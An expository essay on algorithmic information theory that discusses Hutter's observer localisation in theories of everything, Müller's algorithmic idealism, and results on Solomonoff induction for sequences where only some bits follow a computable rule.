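The even process sent its symbols directly to the predictor, so a program for the machine was also a program for the observations. An observer inside a universe receives only a tiny part of it. A program that generates the whole universe doesn't specify which part the observer receives, and can't be used to predict observations without this information. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory must include the observer's location, and that the bits needed to state it must count towards the theory's length.

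### One program for the universe, one for the camera

Hutter uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about how to model a human. The camera may be fixed in place on Earth or mounted on a robot, and it records to a binary file that grows over time. Scientific instruments need no special treatment, because the camera films the dial of a device that reacts to an electron, not the electron itself.

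A program $q$ generates the universe as one long string $u$, which we can imagine as the data file of a three-dimensional film of everything that ever happens. A second program $s$ reads $u$ and extracts the camera's recording $o$:

$$U(q)=u,\qquad U(s,u)=o$$

The program $s$ has to specify where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register. Hutter calls this *observer localisation*. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes it as the part of a theory that extracts our subjective experience from the computed universe. A pair $(q,s)$ is what Hutter calls a complete theory of everything. Among the pairs that reproduce the recording so far, his rule selects the one with the smallest total length:

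$$\min_{q,s}\big\{\ell(q)+\ell(s)\;:\;o^{qs}_{1:t}=o^{\text{true}}_{1:t}\big\}$$

Running the selected pair for longer then gives the forecast.

The rule assumes that the world is computable, that the camera's recording is a computable function of it, and that the world exists independently of any observer. Hutter argues that a string of bits can describe the universe even if space is continuous, as physics usually treats it. One can list all points of space and time with rational coordinates and write a 1 for each point that a particle occupies and a 0 for every other point. This string describes a universe made of tiny balls exactly.

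### A universe that contains every string

If only the length of $q$ counted, an absurd theory would win. Write the natural numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111 and so on. Joined together they give

$$11011100101110111\dots$$

A program of a line or two prints this string forever. The string contains every finite string of bits, so if a finite data file can describe our universe perfectly, the program's output includes that file.

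To predict anything with it, we would need to know where in the string we are. In Hutter's example, someone who knew they were in the centre of 001011011 could predict 0010 to the left and 1011 to the right. But the data file of our universe, read as a binary number $u$, is the $u$-th number in the list, so its address is the file itself and takes as many bits to give as writing out the whole universe.

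No ordering of the strings would make most addresses much shorter than the strings themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, and at most $2^{n-10}$ of them can start within the first $2^{n-10}$ positions, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have an address more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Locating the recording so far doesn't help predict the rest either. Suppose $s$ gives the address where the recording first appears. The recording is followed there by whatever the list of numbers happens to contain next, and by every other continuation somewhere else in the list. If the next stretch of film doesn't match what follows at that address, $s$ needs a new address, typically longer by about one bit for every bit of new film. The total length grows as fast as the recording, so the theory compresses nothing. Hutter calls it a theory of nothing. An infinite sequence of coin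 tosses has the same defect, since it also contains every finite string.

### All computable universes

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a less wasteful multiverse, which contains every universe that a program can generate. One short program can generate all of them. Their bits can be arranged in a table, with one row for each program's output. The rows never end, so the generator works along the diagonals rather than finishing one row at a time. It produces the first bit of the first universe, then the second bit of the first and the first bit of the second, and so on, eventually reaching every bit in the table.

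This theory predicts nothing on its own either, because every computable continuation of the recording occurs in some universe in the table. The observer has to specify the right row, whose label is the program $q$ for our universe. The total length is $\ell(q)+\ell(s)$ plus a constant for the generator and the instructions that extract a row. Whatever theory physicists eventually find, its multiverse version is therefore slightly longer and nearly as good.

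To get an idea of the size of $q$, Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version on a universal machine might be a tenth of that. This gives somewhere between 16,000 and 160,000 bits. (He calls these numbers a quick rule of thumb.)

| Theory | Program for the universe | Address of the observer |
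|---|---|---|
| Every finite string | a line or two | as long as our universe written out |
| Every computable universe | short | the program for our universe, plus a place in it |
| Standard model plus gravity | 16,000 to 160,000 bits | a place in our universe |

The last two theories always make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay fixed at a value that depends on the reference machine. Hutter's rule therefore can't determine whether the other universes exist, but it explains why they don't help with prediction.

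### A place in our universe costs about 111 bits

The remaining entry in the table is the address of one observer in our own universe. Hutter estimates it by counting. Suppose $s$ sorts all stars by the date of their formation and gives the Sun's number in that list. With about $10^{11}$ galaxies of $10^{11}$ stars each, and a factor of three for stars that have already burnt out, the number takes

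$$\log_2\big(3\times10^{11}\times10^{11}\big)\approx 75\text{ bits}$$

Picking out Earth from eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, less than one per cent of the lower guess for the number of bits needed to specify the laws of physics.

The full length of $s$ must be more than these 111 bits, which encode only the serial numbers. $s$ must also include routines that recognise stars, planets and people in the raw string $u$, sort them, and compute what reaches a person's eyes or a camera's sensor. Using coordinates in space and time instead would make the sorting unnecessary but the address somewhat longer. The routines could easily take more bits than the serial numbers, but their length doesn't depend on the number of stars, which is what matters for the argument about large universes.

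The serial numbers lengthen very slowly as the number of stars grows. A universe with a thousand times as many stars adds 10 bits to the address, and one with a billion billion times as many adds 60. The program $q$ needn't grow, since the same laws and the same simple beginning can produce any number of stars. Leaving out the distant stars could even make the program longer. It would have to specify where the generated region ends and list the light and other influences that cross the boundary, which the full program computes from the laws. We can therefore expect the shortest pair to generate an enormous universe, most of which the camera never films.

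Hutter uses this argument to justify theories that place us at a random location in a vast universe. Moving the Earth from the centre of the world to third place among the planets was painful historically, but it adds 3 bits to the observer's address. If a theory of a large universe correctly predicts a few hundred bits of the recording that its rivals can't, that gain outweighs the 111-bit address. Enlarging the universe stops being worthwhile when it no longer shortens $q$ or improves the predictions. Expanding to all computable universes saves about as many bits as it adds, but including all strings adds far more than it saves.

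A planet in a remote galaxy may not affect any pixel of the recording, and knowing about it may not improve any forecast. If so, it is irrelevant on the causal and predictive readings. The descriptive reading, on which a thing is relevant if it appears in the shortest program, is ambiguous here. The text of $q$ contains laws that produce the planet but no instruction about that planet in particular, while the output of $q$ contains the planet in full detail. A predictor that uses $q$ therefore needs no extra bits to include the planet, or to include regions whose light can never arrive. It would need extra bits only to pick the planet out.

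A conspicuous place may have an address much shorter than a serial number, which matters if somebody can choose where to simulate an observer. The average star has no such short address, and for most observers counting the possible locations gives a fair estimate of the address length.

### Theories that get part of the recording wrong

No existing theory reproduces a whole recording. The heliocentric model gives the positions of the planets but says nothing about the cars in the street, and it gets the planets slightly wrong as well. Hutter handles such theories by adding a table $b$ that supplies every bit the theory leaves blank or gets wrong. The rule then selects the theory with the smallest

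$$\ell(q)+\ell(b)+\ell(s)$$

The table for a real recording would be gigantic, but most of it doesn't affect the comparison. If neither of two rival theories predicts the cars, both tables contain the same entries for the cars, and these cancel. We only need to compare the theories on the bits that at least one of them predicts. A wrong bit takes more information to correct than a blank one takes to fill in, because the table has to record where the error is. Locating an isolated error in a million-bit recording takes about 20 bits. When the errors follow a pattern, a short correction program can replace the list of locations.

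Hutter applies the rule to the old dispute about the planets, taking as the recording all astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes the sky as seen from Earth, so its $s$ is simple. Its $q$ is complicated, because each planet moves on its own system of circles upon circles. The heliocentric model has a simpler $q$, but its $s$ must convert orbits around the Sun into directions seen from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better exactly when

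$$\ell(q^G)-\ell(q^H)\;>\;\ell(s^H)-\ell(s^G)$$

where $G$ and $H$ stand for the two models. The right-hand side is the price of the coordinate conversion, which is one piece of geometry for all the planets. The geocentric model, by contrast, has to build the effect of the Earth's yearly motion into the circles of every planet separately.

Neither model fitted perfectly, so the tables of errors count too. Hutter notes that Copernicus's first heliocentric model predicted no better than the geocentric one, and that Kepler's refined version later outperformed the geocentric model. In Copernicus's day, the case for the heliocentric model therefore depended on the lengths of $q$ and $s$. Copernicus still used small circles upon circles, so the saving may have been modest. Kepler's version has a shorter error table. Suppose, for illustration, that the tables contain 10,000 planetary positions and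 that the geocentric errors are four times as large as Kepler's. The geocentric model then needs about two more bits of correction per position, or 20,000 bits in all, which is more than Hutter's lower guess for the whole of modern physics.

Because shared blanks cancel, something can also be "irrelevant" in the sense that it doesn't affect the comparison between two models. The cars appear in the recording and affect it as directly as anything does, but they make no difference to the choice between two models of the planets. They would matter again if someone proposed a theory of traffic. A predictor that adopts the better planetary model still has no forecast for the cars.

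Truly random events need a different treatment, because no program can predict them. Hutter replaces the two programs by probability rules: $Q$ gives the probability of each possible universe and $S$ the probability of each recording in it. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\ell(Q)+\ell(S)+|\log_2 P(o)|,\qquad P(o)=\sum_u S(o\mid u)\,Q(u)$$

The last term in the first expression is the number of bits needed to write down the recording once the probabilities are known. A recording with probability 1/1024 takes ten bits. $P(o)$ sums over all universes, so random events that leave no trace in the recording drop out of it, as the idle coin did in the even process. Only randomness that the camera picks up adds to the length. For quantum theories this term is huge, but it is the same for any two theories that give the recording the same probability.

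### How much depends on the machine and on the split

Replacing the universal machine can change every length in these comparisons by the length of an interpreter, which could well exceed 111 bits. The verdict on the universe of all strings holds regardless, because its address keeps growing with the recording while the interpreter's length stays fixed. Kepler's advantage also holds given enough observations. Near ties are less secure. Hutter estimates that string theory, a candidate for unifying gravity with the other forces, needs about as many bits as the standard model plus gravity, because it is more elegant but requires specifying how its extra dimensions are folded up. He would like somebody to do the count properly, but even then the result might depend on the machine.

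He also justifies the preference for short theories itself, using the same count of padded programs that led Rathmanner and Hutter to the universal prior. He assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some large length. But he makes this argument only for observers who see their entire universe, for whom $s$ merely copies $u$, so it does not cover localisation. Extending it to the camera requires a further assumption, for instance that coin tosses select $s$ as well as $q$, which gives each pair the weight $2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(s)}$.

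Once each pair has a weight, it is not obvious why one should keep only the shortest. Suppose the shortest pair has 1,000 bits and predicts a 0, while eight other pairs have 1,002 bits each and predict a 1. Each of the eight has a quarter of the shortest pair's weight, so together they have twice its weight. Hutter's rule predicts a 0 with certainty, but adding up the weights of all nine pairs gives a 1 a probability of 2/3. Hutter concedes in his technical remarks that such cases can matter in theory, though they seldom do in practice, and says that weighting all theories by their length avoids the problem.

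The difference appears when two places match the recording equally well. Suppose there are two identical cameras in identical rooms, and the light in one room will fail tonight. Both addresses reproduce the recording so far. The shortest-pair rule selects the room with the shorter address, even if it is shorter by a single bit, and predicts light or darkness with full confidence. With a one-bit difference, summing would give that room a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3. That seems more sensible, though it is odd that the length of an address should make one room twice as probable as the other.

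The split into two programs is harder to defend, because a predictor that scores only its own observations gains nothing by separating the universe from the observer. Any pair can be merged into one program that runs $q$ and passes its output to $s$, which adds only a constant to the length. Conversely, any single program $p$ for the recording can become a pair if $p$ serves as the "universe" and $s$ copies its output, or if $q$ prints only zeros and $s$ ignores them and runs $p$. The shortest pair is therefore as long as the shortest single program, up to a constant, and the sum over all pairs agrees with the universal prior up to a constant factor.

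This weakens Hutter's suggestion that one might try to treat a non-trivial $q$ in the best pair as evidence for an objective reality. A pair whose $s$ contains all of physics and whose universe is blank is longer by at most a constant, and on some machines it is shorter. Hutter also lists the existence of an objective world among his assumptions. A comment on the forum post *Solomonoff’s solipsism* correctly distinguishes the models, which may contain any number of entities, from the predictions, which are only probability distributions over sequences.

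Separating the laws from the observer's address saves bits when a theory has to account for several observers, because they can share the same laws. With 16,000 bits for the laws and 111 for each address, two cameras' recordings take 16,222 bits together, compared with 32,222 if each has a separate theory. A physicist who reads other people's results gets some of this benefit from a single recording, because that recording includes the reports. One set of laws then explains both the physicist's own measurements and the numbers in the journals. This is a better reason to believe in a common world than the form of the selection rule.

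### Müller's alternative: start with the observer

If physics can be included in either program, a theory could also start without an external universe. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) develops such a theory. It begins with an observer's state, a finite string of bits that contains everything the observer currently perceives and remembers. The state grows one bit at a time, and the normalised universal prior gives the chance of each next bit. The theory contains nothing else at the fundamental level. Müller treats these probabilities as the actual chances of what will happen to the observer, whereas Solomonoff used them as a method of forecasting.

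An apparent external world comes out as a theorem. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability rule for sequences of bits. Müller proves that, with probability at least

$$2^{-K(\mu)}$$

the chances of the observer's next bit converge to those given by $\mu$. If $\mu$ had really generated the bits, Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee this convergence with probability 1. And the universal prior gives any set of sequences at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The sequences on which the convergence happens therefore keep at least that much probability when the universal prior itself generates the bits.

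Once the chances have settled down to $\mu$, the observer can predict by imagining the computation that a short program for $\mu$ would carry out. This computation starts in a simple state, follows fixed rules and becomes more complicated as it runs. Müller identifies it with what we call the external world, and its starting state with the Big Bang. A *locator function* reads the observer's state off the computation, as $s$ does for Hutter's camera. Here too, locating the observer adds to the program's length. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) notes that both the world and "your place in it" must be simple, because a program for $\mu$ has to specify both.

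The theorem guarantees a rule $\mu$ of 1,000 bits a probability of only $2^{-1000}$. The guaranteed probability halves with each extra bit, so it is higher for simple laws than for complicated ones, but it doesn't follow that an observer will probably find any stable laws at all. Müller says he doesn't know whether convergence to some computable rule has a total probability of 1. He expects a weaker form of lawful behaviour to hold in all cases, and leaves the question to future work.

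Other people pose a problem for a theory that begins with one observer's bits. Suppose Alice meets Bob in her apparent world. Her world gives probabilities for what happens to the Bob she sees, and the universal prior gives probabilities for what Bob himself will experience. Müller proves that the two converge as Bob's state grows, provided Bob keeps receiving new bits and never forgets any. To that extent, Alice and Bob share a world. If Bob's state is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with his location in it, the two sets of probabilities will in general differ, and the Bob she sees is then a poor guide to what Bob experiences. Müller first called such figures "probabilistic zombies" and now calls them "changelings".

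Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance in a very large universe, complete with false memories. Suppose that one ordinary person and $10^{90}$ chance fluctuations have exactly the same memories. Müller compares locator functions rather than counting observers, which would imply that the person should expect to turn out to be a fluctuation and see something bizarre in the next moment. A locator function that follows the ordinary person can be simple and still produce the right memories with reasonable probability. One that moves from fluctuation to fluctuation will almost never produce these memories, and one that searches for them must contain a full description of them. The address of a Boltzmann brain therefore takes about as many bits as its memories written out, as with any entry in the universe of all strings. The number of fluctuations doesn't shorten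 the address, because chance also produces vast numbers of brains with other memories.

Müller calls the quantitative rule behind this result a reasonable conjecture but doesn't prove it. Hutter's framework would lead to the same conclusion, because $\ell(s)$ includes the locator's length. The puzzle about Boltzmann brains is therefore no reason to prefer Müller's starting point to Hutter's.

Cases where the observer's location is unclear might be a better reason. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) takes as its central question what one should believe one will experience next, rather than what is the case in the world. Slides from a 2026 talk by Müller describe the usual way of answering it, which is close to Hutter's: find your location in the world, model how the universe evolves, and take your local part of the result. He argues that this method sometimes fails. In one of his examples,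 a dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and run it as a simulation, and asks whether they will wake up in the simulation. A complete description of the hospital and the computer doesn't contain the answer. In Müller's theory, the answer depends on what universal induction would predict from the patient's state. The patient might well experience a simulated world with simple rules, but probably not an elaborate paradise designed for them.

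Hutter's framework does apply to copying, however. If somebody copies the camera's file onto two machines, two programs $s$ fit the file so far, and their lengths give them weights. One can doubt that these weights mean anything, but the same doubt applies to Müller's chances, which also come from program lengths.

Müller's second kind of failure involves several observers. In some quantum thought experiments, an observer makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory while a colleague outside treats the whole laboratory as a quantum system. Bong and colleagues proved in 2020 that, if quantum theory holds for such observers, at least one of three assumptions must be false: that influences are local, that experimenters can choose their settings freely, or that every observed event is an absolute fact. Giving up the third would be awkward for Hutter, because his string $u$ is meant to contain every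 observer's recording. He could give up one of the others instead, or let $u$ contain all branches of a quantum many-worlds universe and have $s$ select a branch. The accompanying experiment used the path of a photon as its "observer", so it doesn't provide direct evidence about people or cameras.

For an ordinary camera the two approaches agree. *Algorithmic Idealism* describes a camera that films Times Square and stores the pictures on a hard disk. If the laws of physics give computable probabilities for the recording, the universal prior's predictions converge to them, whether or not one regards the square as fundamental. Müller hopes that success with public observations will build trust in his theory's private predictions. But someone who believes in an external world and forecasts by Solomonoff induction makes the same public predictions, so these observations can't favour Müller's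 view over belief in an external world. His view instead offers an explanation of why the world looks lawful, and the strength of that explanation depends on the open question about convergence.

Müller handles the choice of universal machine by counting as predictions only statements that hold for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness that affects Hutter's near ties, but it also rules out most statements about a particular next bit, since a suitable machine can give that bit almost any probability. Hutter's 111 bits would have no fundamental meaning in such a theory. The remaining predictions are mainly about the long run.

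The present version of the theory is also least realistic in the long run, because its observers never lose a bit of information. Unlike a person, a hard disk may come close to this. Hutter mentions the same difficulty and suggests recording a person's nerve signals from birth, or allowing for uncertain memories. The problem is more serious for Müller, because in his theory the observer's state alone determines what happens next. *Algorithmic Idealism* lists building a model with forgetting as unfinished work.

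## A sequence in which only every second bit follows a rule

The even process and Hutter's camera both came with a computable rule for the whole recording. An observer may not be so lucky. Part of what it sees could follow a simple rule while the rest follows no rule that a computer can carry out. Hutter reduced this situation to a small puzzle, which he posed in a 2005 book and listed again in 2009 among the open problems of the field. Take a binary sequence in which every bit at an even position copies the bit before it:

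$$00\;11\;00\;00\;11\;00\;\dots$$

The odd bits follow no computable rule, and the even bits copy them. Hutter remarks that every child will soon notice the copying and, after a while, predict the even bits perfectly. At the time, nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would do the same.

This puzzle is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the relevant environment. The source of the odd bits affects every observation, since each odd bit is itself an observation and also determines the next one. On the causal reading, the source is therefore relevant, yet no program can represent it. The odd bits also don't meet the definition of irrelevant information that Hutter gives elsewhere, which is information statistically independent of future observations and rewards. The predictor has to read each odd bit and remember it for one step, but it was unclear whether it must also be able to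 forecast the odd bits before it can learn the copying rule.

### Why the standard bound doesn't apply

Solomonoff's error bound assumes that some computable distribution $\mu$ generates the whole sequence. If a fair coin produces the odd bits, $\mu$ is very simple. It gives each value of an odd bit probability one half and makes each even bit copy the bit before it. The bound then applies and is small. But the odd bits could also come from an opponent who always picks the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Or they could record which programs eventually stop, with 1 for those that do and 0 for those that run forever, a list that no program can compute. In such cases the mixture may contain no true hypothesis.

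A Bayesian predictor can fail badly when none of its hypotheses is true. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) describes a predictor that believes it is watching a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. If heads and tails alternate, its probability for heads settles at one half, the best its hypotheses allow. If they come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the probability never settles. At the end of each run, the predictor gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that has just stopped appearing. The universal predictor would learn both sequences because they are computable, but it has no such guarantee when the odd bits are incomputable.

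Using the simple coin-and-copy distribution as a stand-in for the truth does not rescue the bound, because the resulting guarantee for the even bits weakens as the predictor does better on the odd bits. A prediction's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the actual symbol, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. The coin-and-copy distribution gives any $n$ correctly copied pairs a probability of $2^{-n}$. It has a weight of, say, $2^{-c}$ in the mixture, so the universal predictor's total loss on the $n$ pairs is at most $n+c$ bits. If its loss were one bit on every odd bit, its total loss on the even bits would be at most $c$ bits. But the predictor may find a partial pattern in the odd bits that reduces its loss on them by 50 bits, and the bound then allows a loss of up to $50+c$ bits on the even bits.

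### The normalised predictor learns the copying

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that the normalised predictor learns the copying. Its probability for the correct even bit tends to 1, whatever the odd bits are. The theorem covers any computable rule that takes the bits so far and outputs either a value for the next bit or nothing. If the rule outputs infinitely many values and all are correct, the predictor's probability for those values tends to 1. The theorem guarantees nothing about the bits for which the rule outputs nothing.

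The proof compares the universal prior $M(x)$, which counts every program whose output begins with $x$, with a second quantity, $m(x)$, which counts only programs that print exactly $x$ and stop. Now consider a program that prints the sequence correctly for a while and then breaks the copying rule. Anyone who knows the rule can run this program, watch for the first break, and stop it there. By breaking the rule the program marks the end of a string, so it can serve as a program that prints that string and stops. Changing the last bit of a string changes $m$ by at most a constant factor. The probability of a wrong even bit at position $n$ is therefore at most a constant times

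$$\frac{m(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}$$

This is roughly the share of programs that stop exactly at this point among those that have been right so far. It tends to 0 along every infinite sequence. The argument doesn't depend on the source of the odd bits, so the predictor doesn't need to model it.

Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller and two colleagues reported in an unpublished private communication in 2010 that this ratio tends to 0. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note that the 2011 result depends on this fact and that they found no public version of it. They supply a proof by showing that the squares of the ratio have a finite sum along every sequence, which implies that the ratio tends to 0.

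The rule must explicitly signal when it passes on a bit. One can predict the 1s in the earlier list of which programs stop by running each program until it stops, but if a program runs forever, this method never gets as far as signalling a pass. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind, but they left the question open, along with what happens if the rule gives only a probability for the next bit.

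### Where the missing probability goes

Normalisation is crucial here, though it hardly matters in most of the theory. Lattimore and colleagues show that, for some choices of the odd-numbered bits, the unnormalised probability of the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1, because programs that stop printing take up part of the total probability.

To see how, one can build a string whose two one-bit continuations together get only a small part of its probability. The procedure takes a number $n$ and starts with the empty string. It runs more and more programs and adds up the weights of those that print each continuation. Whenever one continuation's weight exceeds $2^{-n}$, the procedure extends the string with the other bit. Each extension discards more than $2^{-n}$ of a total weight of at most 1, so there are fewer than $2^n$ extensions. After the last one, the two continuations together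 weigh at most $2^{1-n}$. But the final string has a short description, because $n$ determines it and takes only about $2\log_2 n$ bits to specify. The string's weight is therefore much larger than that of its continuations. For $n=20$, the continuations together get about one part in 1,300 of the string's weight, up to a constant factor.

Lattimore and colleagues join increasingly long strings of this kind into an infinite sequence and then write every bit twice. A program that used to stop after the $n$-th bit can now stop between that bit and its copy, so part of the probability is again lost just before a copied bit.

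The missing probability doesn't go to the wrong bit, however. Suppose the unnormalised predictor gives 0.3 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.699 to the possibility that the output has ended. Normalising gives the correct bit 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997. Someone who always guesses the likelier bit will eventually be right every time with either version. What fails is only the stated probability, and it fails because the unnormalised predictor takes seriously the possibility that no further observation will come. (Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that this failure occurs for some versions of the universal prior but not for all.)

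### How large the errors can be

Convergence alone doesn't tell us how many errors come first. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error on the rule-governed bits stays below a constant times the length of the rule, as it does when a program generates the whole sequence. Fifteen years later, Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it doesn't. Let $e_n$ be the normalised predictor's probability for the wrong value of the $n$-th copied bit. For some choices of the odd bits, the sum of the $e_n$ is infinite. It grows very slowly, and their proof guarantees only that infinitely often

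$$\sum_{n\le N}e_n\;\ge\; c\,\frac{\log N}{\log\log N}$$

for some constant $c>0$. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction on the right is about 4.6 after a million copied bits and 7.5 after a million million.

Errors can tend to 0 and still have an infinite sum. If the error at the $n$-th copied bit were $1/n$, the total would pass every limit, although the squares would add up to only about 1.64. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that something similar is true in general. For every power $\gamma>1$, and for every rule that a program of $k$ bits can check,

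$$\sum_n e_n^{\gamma}\;\le\; C\,k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and the reference machine. The predictor therefore guesses wrong only finitely often. A wrong guess means an error of at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squares, so the number of wrong guesses is at most four times the bound for $\gamma=2$.

This bound is exponential in the length of the rule. For a rule of 20 bits and $\gamma=2$, it is about $10^{17}$ times the constant, whereas a fully computable sequence with a program of 20 bits has a total error of about 14 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible for general rules. A child might notice the copying after a dozen pairs, but the theory doesn't yet guarantee that the universal predictor will. For so short a rule, though, the bound may be far larger than the actual error.

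They get a much better bound for classification, where the sequence alternates between inputs and labels and a computable function $f$ gives the label for each input. If a program of $k$ bits computes $f$ within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the errors on the labels, each raised to the power $\gamma$, is at most a constant times

$$k^{1+\gamma}\,(\log k)^{2\gamma}$$

The improvement is possible because all candidate classifiers must make predictions at the same places, so one can use the old method of following the majority. Starting with fewer than $2^k$ candidates, each wrong majority prediction eliminates at least half of those remaining, so there can be at most $k$ wrong predictions. This method doesn't work with general rules, because one candidate may predict a bit where another makes no prediction.

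### A game between two players

Both the good and the bad news come from a game on the tree of all binary strings. Alice places weights on strings, up to a total of 1. Bob sends one unit of flow from the root of the tree towards longer strings, and at each fork he may divide it. The players take turns, and each may add to what is already there but never take anything back. Alice wins if some path through the tree has

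$$\sum_x\left(\frac{\text{Alice's weight on }x}{\text{Bob's flow through }x}\right)^{\gamma}>s$$

where $s$ is a limit agreed beforehand. Alice's weights represent the probability of breaking the rule after each string, and Bob's flow represents the probability of getting there while obeying it. Neither player can take anything back because one can only approximate the universal prior from below, by running more programs for longer and adding their weights as their output appears.

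If Bob has a computable winning strategy, his flow defines a hypothesis that the universal prior includes with some fixed weight, so the prior's errors are at most a constant factor worse than his. If Alice has a computable winning strategy, the prior includes her weights in the same way, and its errors accumulate on some sequence.

With $\gamma=1$ and $s=1$, Alice can win in two moves. She first puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. To keep the sum from exceeding 1, Bob must send at least half of his flow through 0. If he sends more than half, less than half is left for the string 1. Alice puts her remaining weight of 1/2 there, and the ratio exceeds 1. If he sends exactly half, all of it must go on to 00. Alice then puts her remaining weight on 01, which Bob can give at most 1/2. The sum along that path is at least

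$$\frac{1/4}{1}+\frac{1/2}{1/2}=\frac54$$

Bob loses because he has to commit flow before he knows where Alice will put the rest. If he had known her moves in advance, he could have divided the flow to suit them and kept every sum at or below 1. Alice can push the sum as high as she likes by repeating the trick on longer strings, but this takes a long time. Even raising it from 1 to 17/16 takes six more bits.

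For any $\gamma>1$, Bob has a winning strategy with a fixed limit. He waits until Alice has accumulated weight at many points on one path, then sends just enough flow down that path, which helps at all these points at once. The limit is 268 for $\gamma=2$ and about 57,000 for $\gamma=1.1$, and it goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Will the sun always rise?

After a long enough run of 0s, the universal prior assigns a probability close to 1 to the 0s continuing forever. Each 0 can stand for a day on which the sun rose. Bauwens and Kuznetsov ask what happens if the observer also has a black box that prints a bit every day, with no claimed connection to the sunrise. The observer then sees a sequence whose odd bits come from the box and whose even bits record the sunrises.

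For some outputs of the box, the predicted chance that the sun will rise on every future day is 0, however many sunrises the observer has seen. The predicted risk that it won't rise the next morning also tends to 0. Both can be true because small daily risks can add up. If the risk on day $n$ is $1/n$, then the risk on day 10,000 is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that the sun rises every day from then until day 1,000,000 is about 1 in 100, and over longer periods the chance falls towards 0. If the risk is $1/n^2$ instead, the chance that the sun rises on every day after day 10,000 is about 0.9999.

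The box contains no information about the sun, so it is irrelevant to an observer who only cares about sunrises, on both the causal and the predictive reading. Yet it can undermine the predictor's long-run confidence. This seems to me the most surprising consequence of the 2026 results, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov give several caveats. The sequences that produce this permanent pessimism are incomputable, and any computable random process has probability 0 of producing one. The observer's long-run expectation also depends on the particular bits the box will print in the future, which the observer learns only day by day. And since it is clear which bits are to be predicted, the observer could treat the box's output as given instead of predicting it. This may not be possible if the observer worries about several overlapping catastrophes, where a bit that is an input for one is part of the outcome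 for another.

### Films whose labels follow a rule

Bauwens and Kuznetsov take the example of a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films by looking at the video files. The rule for the labels should be fairly simple, but a realistic distribution over films might be extremely complex, and it isn't even clear what "realistic" would mean. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier takes 1,000 bits and that a program of $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes, could generate all the films. (That is generous, since a single film can be larger.)

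If the predictor has to predict films and labels as one sequence, the standard bound on its total error is about $10^9\times\ln 2$, or 693 million. The total error on a million labels can't exceed a million, so the bound is useless. Nearly all of it allows for errors made while learning to predict the films, which isn't part of the task.

The alternative is to let the predictor condition on the films without predicting them. Alexey Chernov, Alexander Shen and colleagues introduced the necessary version of the universal prior in 2008, under the name *online* algorithmic probability. Its programs receive each film as an input and have to print only the label. The arrival of a film leaves every program's weight unchanged, and only a wrong label eliminates a program. If a program of $k$ bits computes the correct labels, the total error is at most

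$$k\ln 2+\text{constant}$$

which is about 693 for the 1,000-bit classifier. As in the proof of Solomonoff's bound, the logarithms of the predictions add up to a total that the weight of the correct program limits, and an error of $1-a$ is at most $\ln(1/a)$. In the ordinary prior, the cost of predicting the films comes between the labels and spoils the addition.

| Method | What the bound limits | Bound |
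|---|---|---|
| Predict films and labels as one sequence | Total error | 693 million |
| Ordinary prior, bound for general rules | Squared errors on labels | about $10^{614}$, times a constant |
| Ordinary prior, bound for time-limited classifiers | Squared errors on labels | about $10^{13}$, times a constant |
| Films as inputs | Total error on labels | 693, plus a constant |

The online version has an advantage in actual error, not only in what can be proved. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the ordinary predictor's total error can be infinite even for a classifier that labels every input 0, while the online version's total error stays finite.

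AIXI already uses the online version, with its own actions in place of the films, but an agent that also has to predict its own actions can't treat them as given inputs. Somebody also has to decide which bits are inputs. That division is already made in a film archive but not in a raw stream of observations, so the child who sees only 0s and 1s has to discover that the odd bits can't be predicted and the even ones are easy to predict.

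### Hypotheses about part of the world

The child's actual hypothesis is probably just that every second bit copies the one before, which doesn't constrain the other bits. Universal induction can't use such a hypothesis directly, because each of its environments must give a probability to every string. Rathmanner and Hutter treat a partial hypothesis like this as the set of all environments that satisfy it. Their example is the claim that a coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time. Under that claim, the probability of two heads in a row can be anywhere between 0.25 and about 0.56, depending on the coin's true bias. Since the hypothesis doesn't give the data a single probability, we can't apply Bayes' theorem to it directly.

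One can fill the gap by averaging over the set. For the copying rule, one might assume that all odd bits are fair coin tosses. This completes the hypothesis but adds a claim about the odd bits that the child never made. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objects that any such averaging commits one to definite predictions about the part one knows nothing about. Every distribution that an agent can work with also has limited computational complexity, so a Bayesian agent has, in her words, "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

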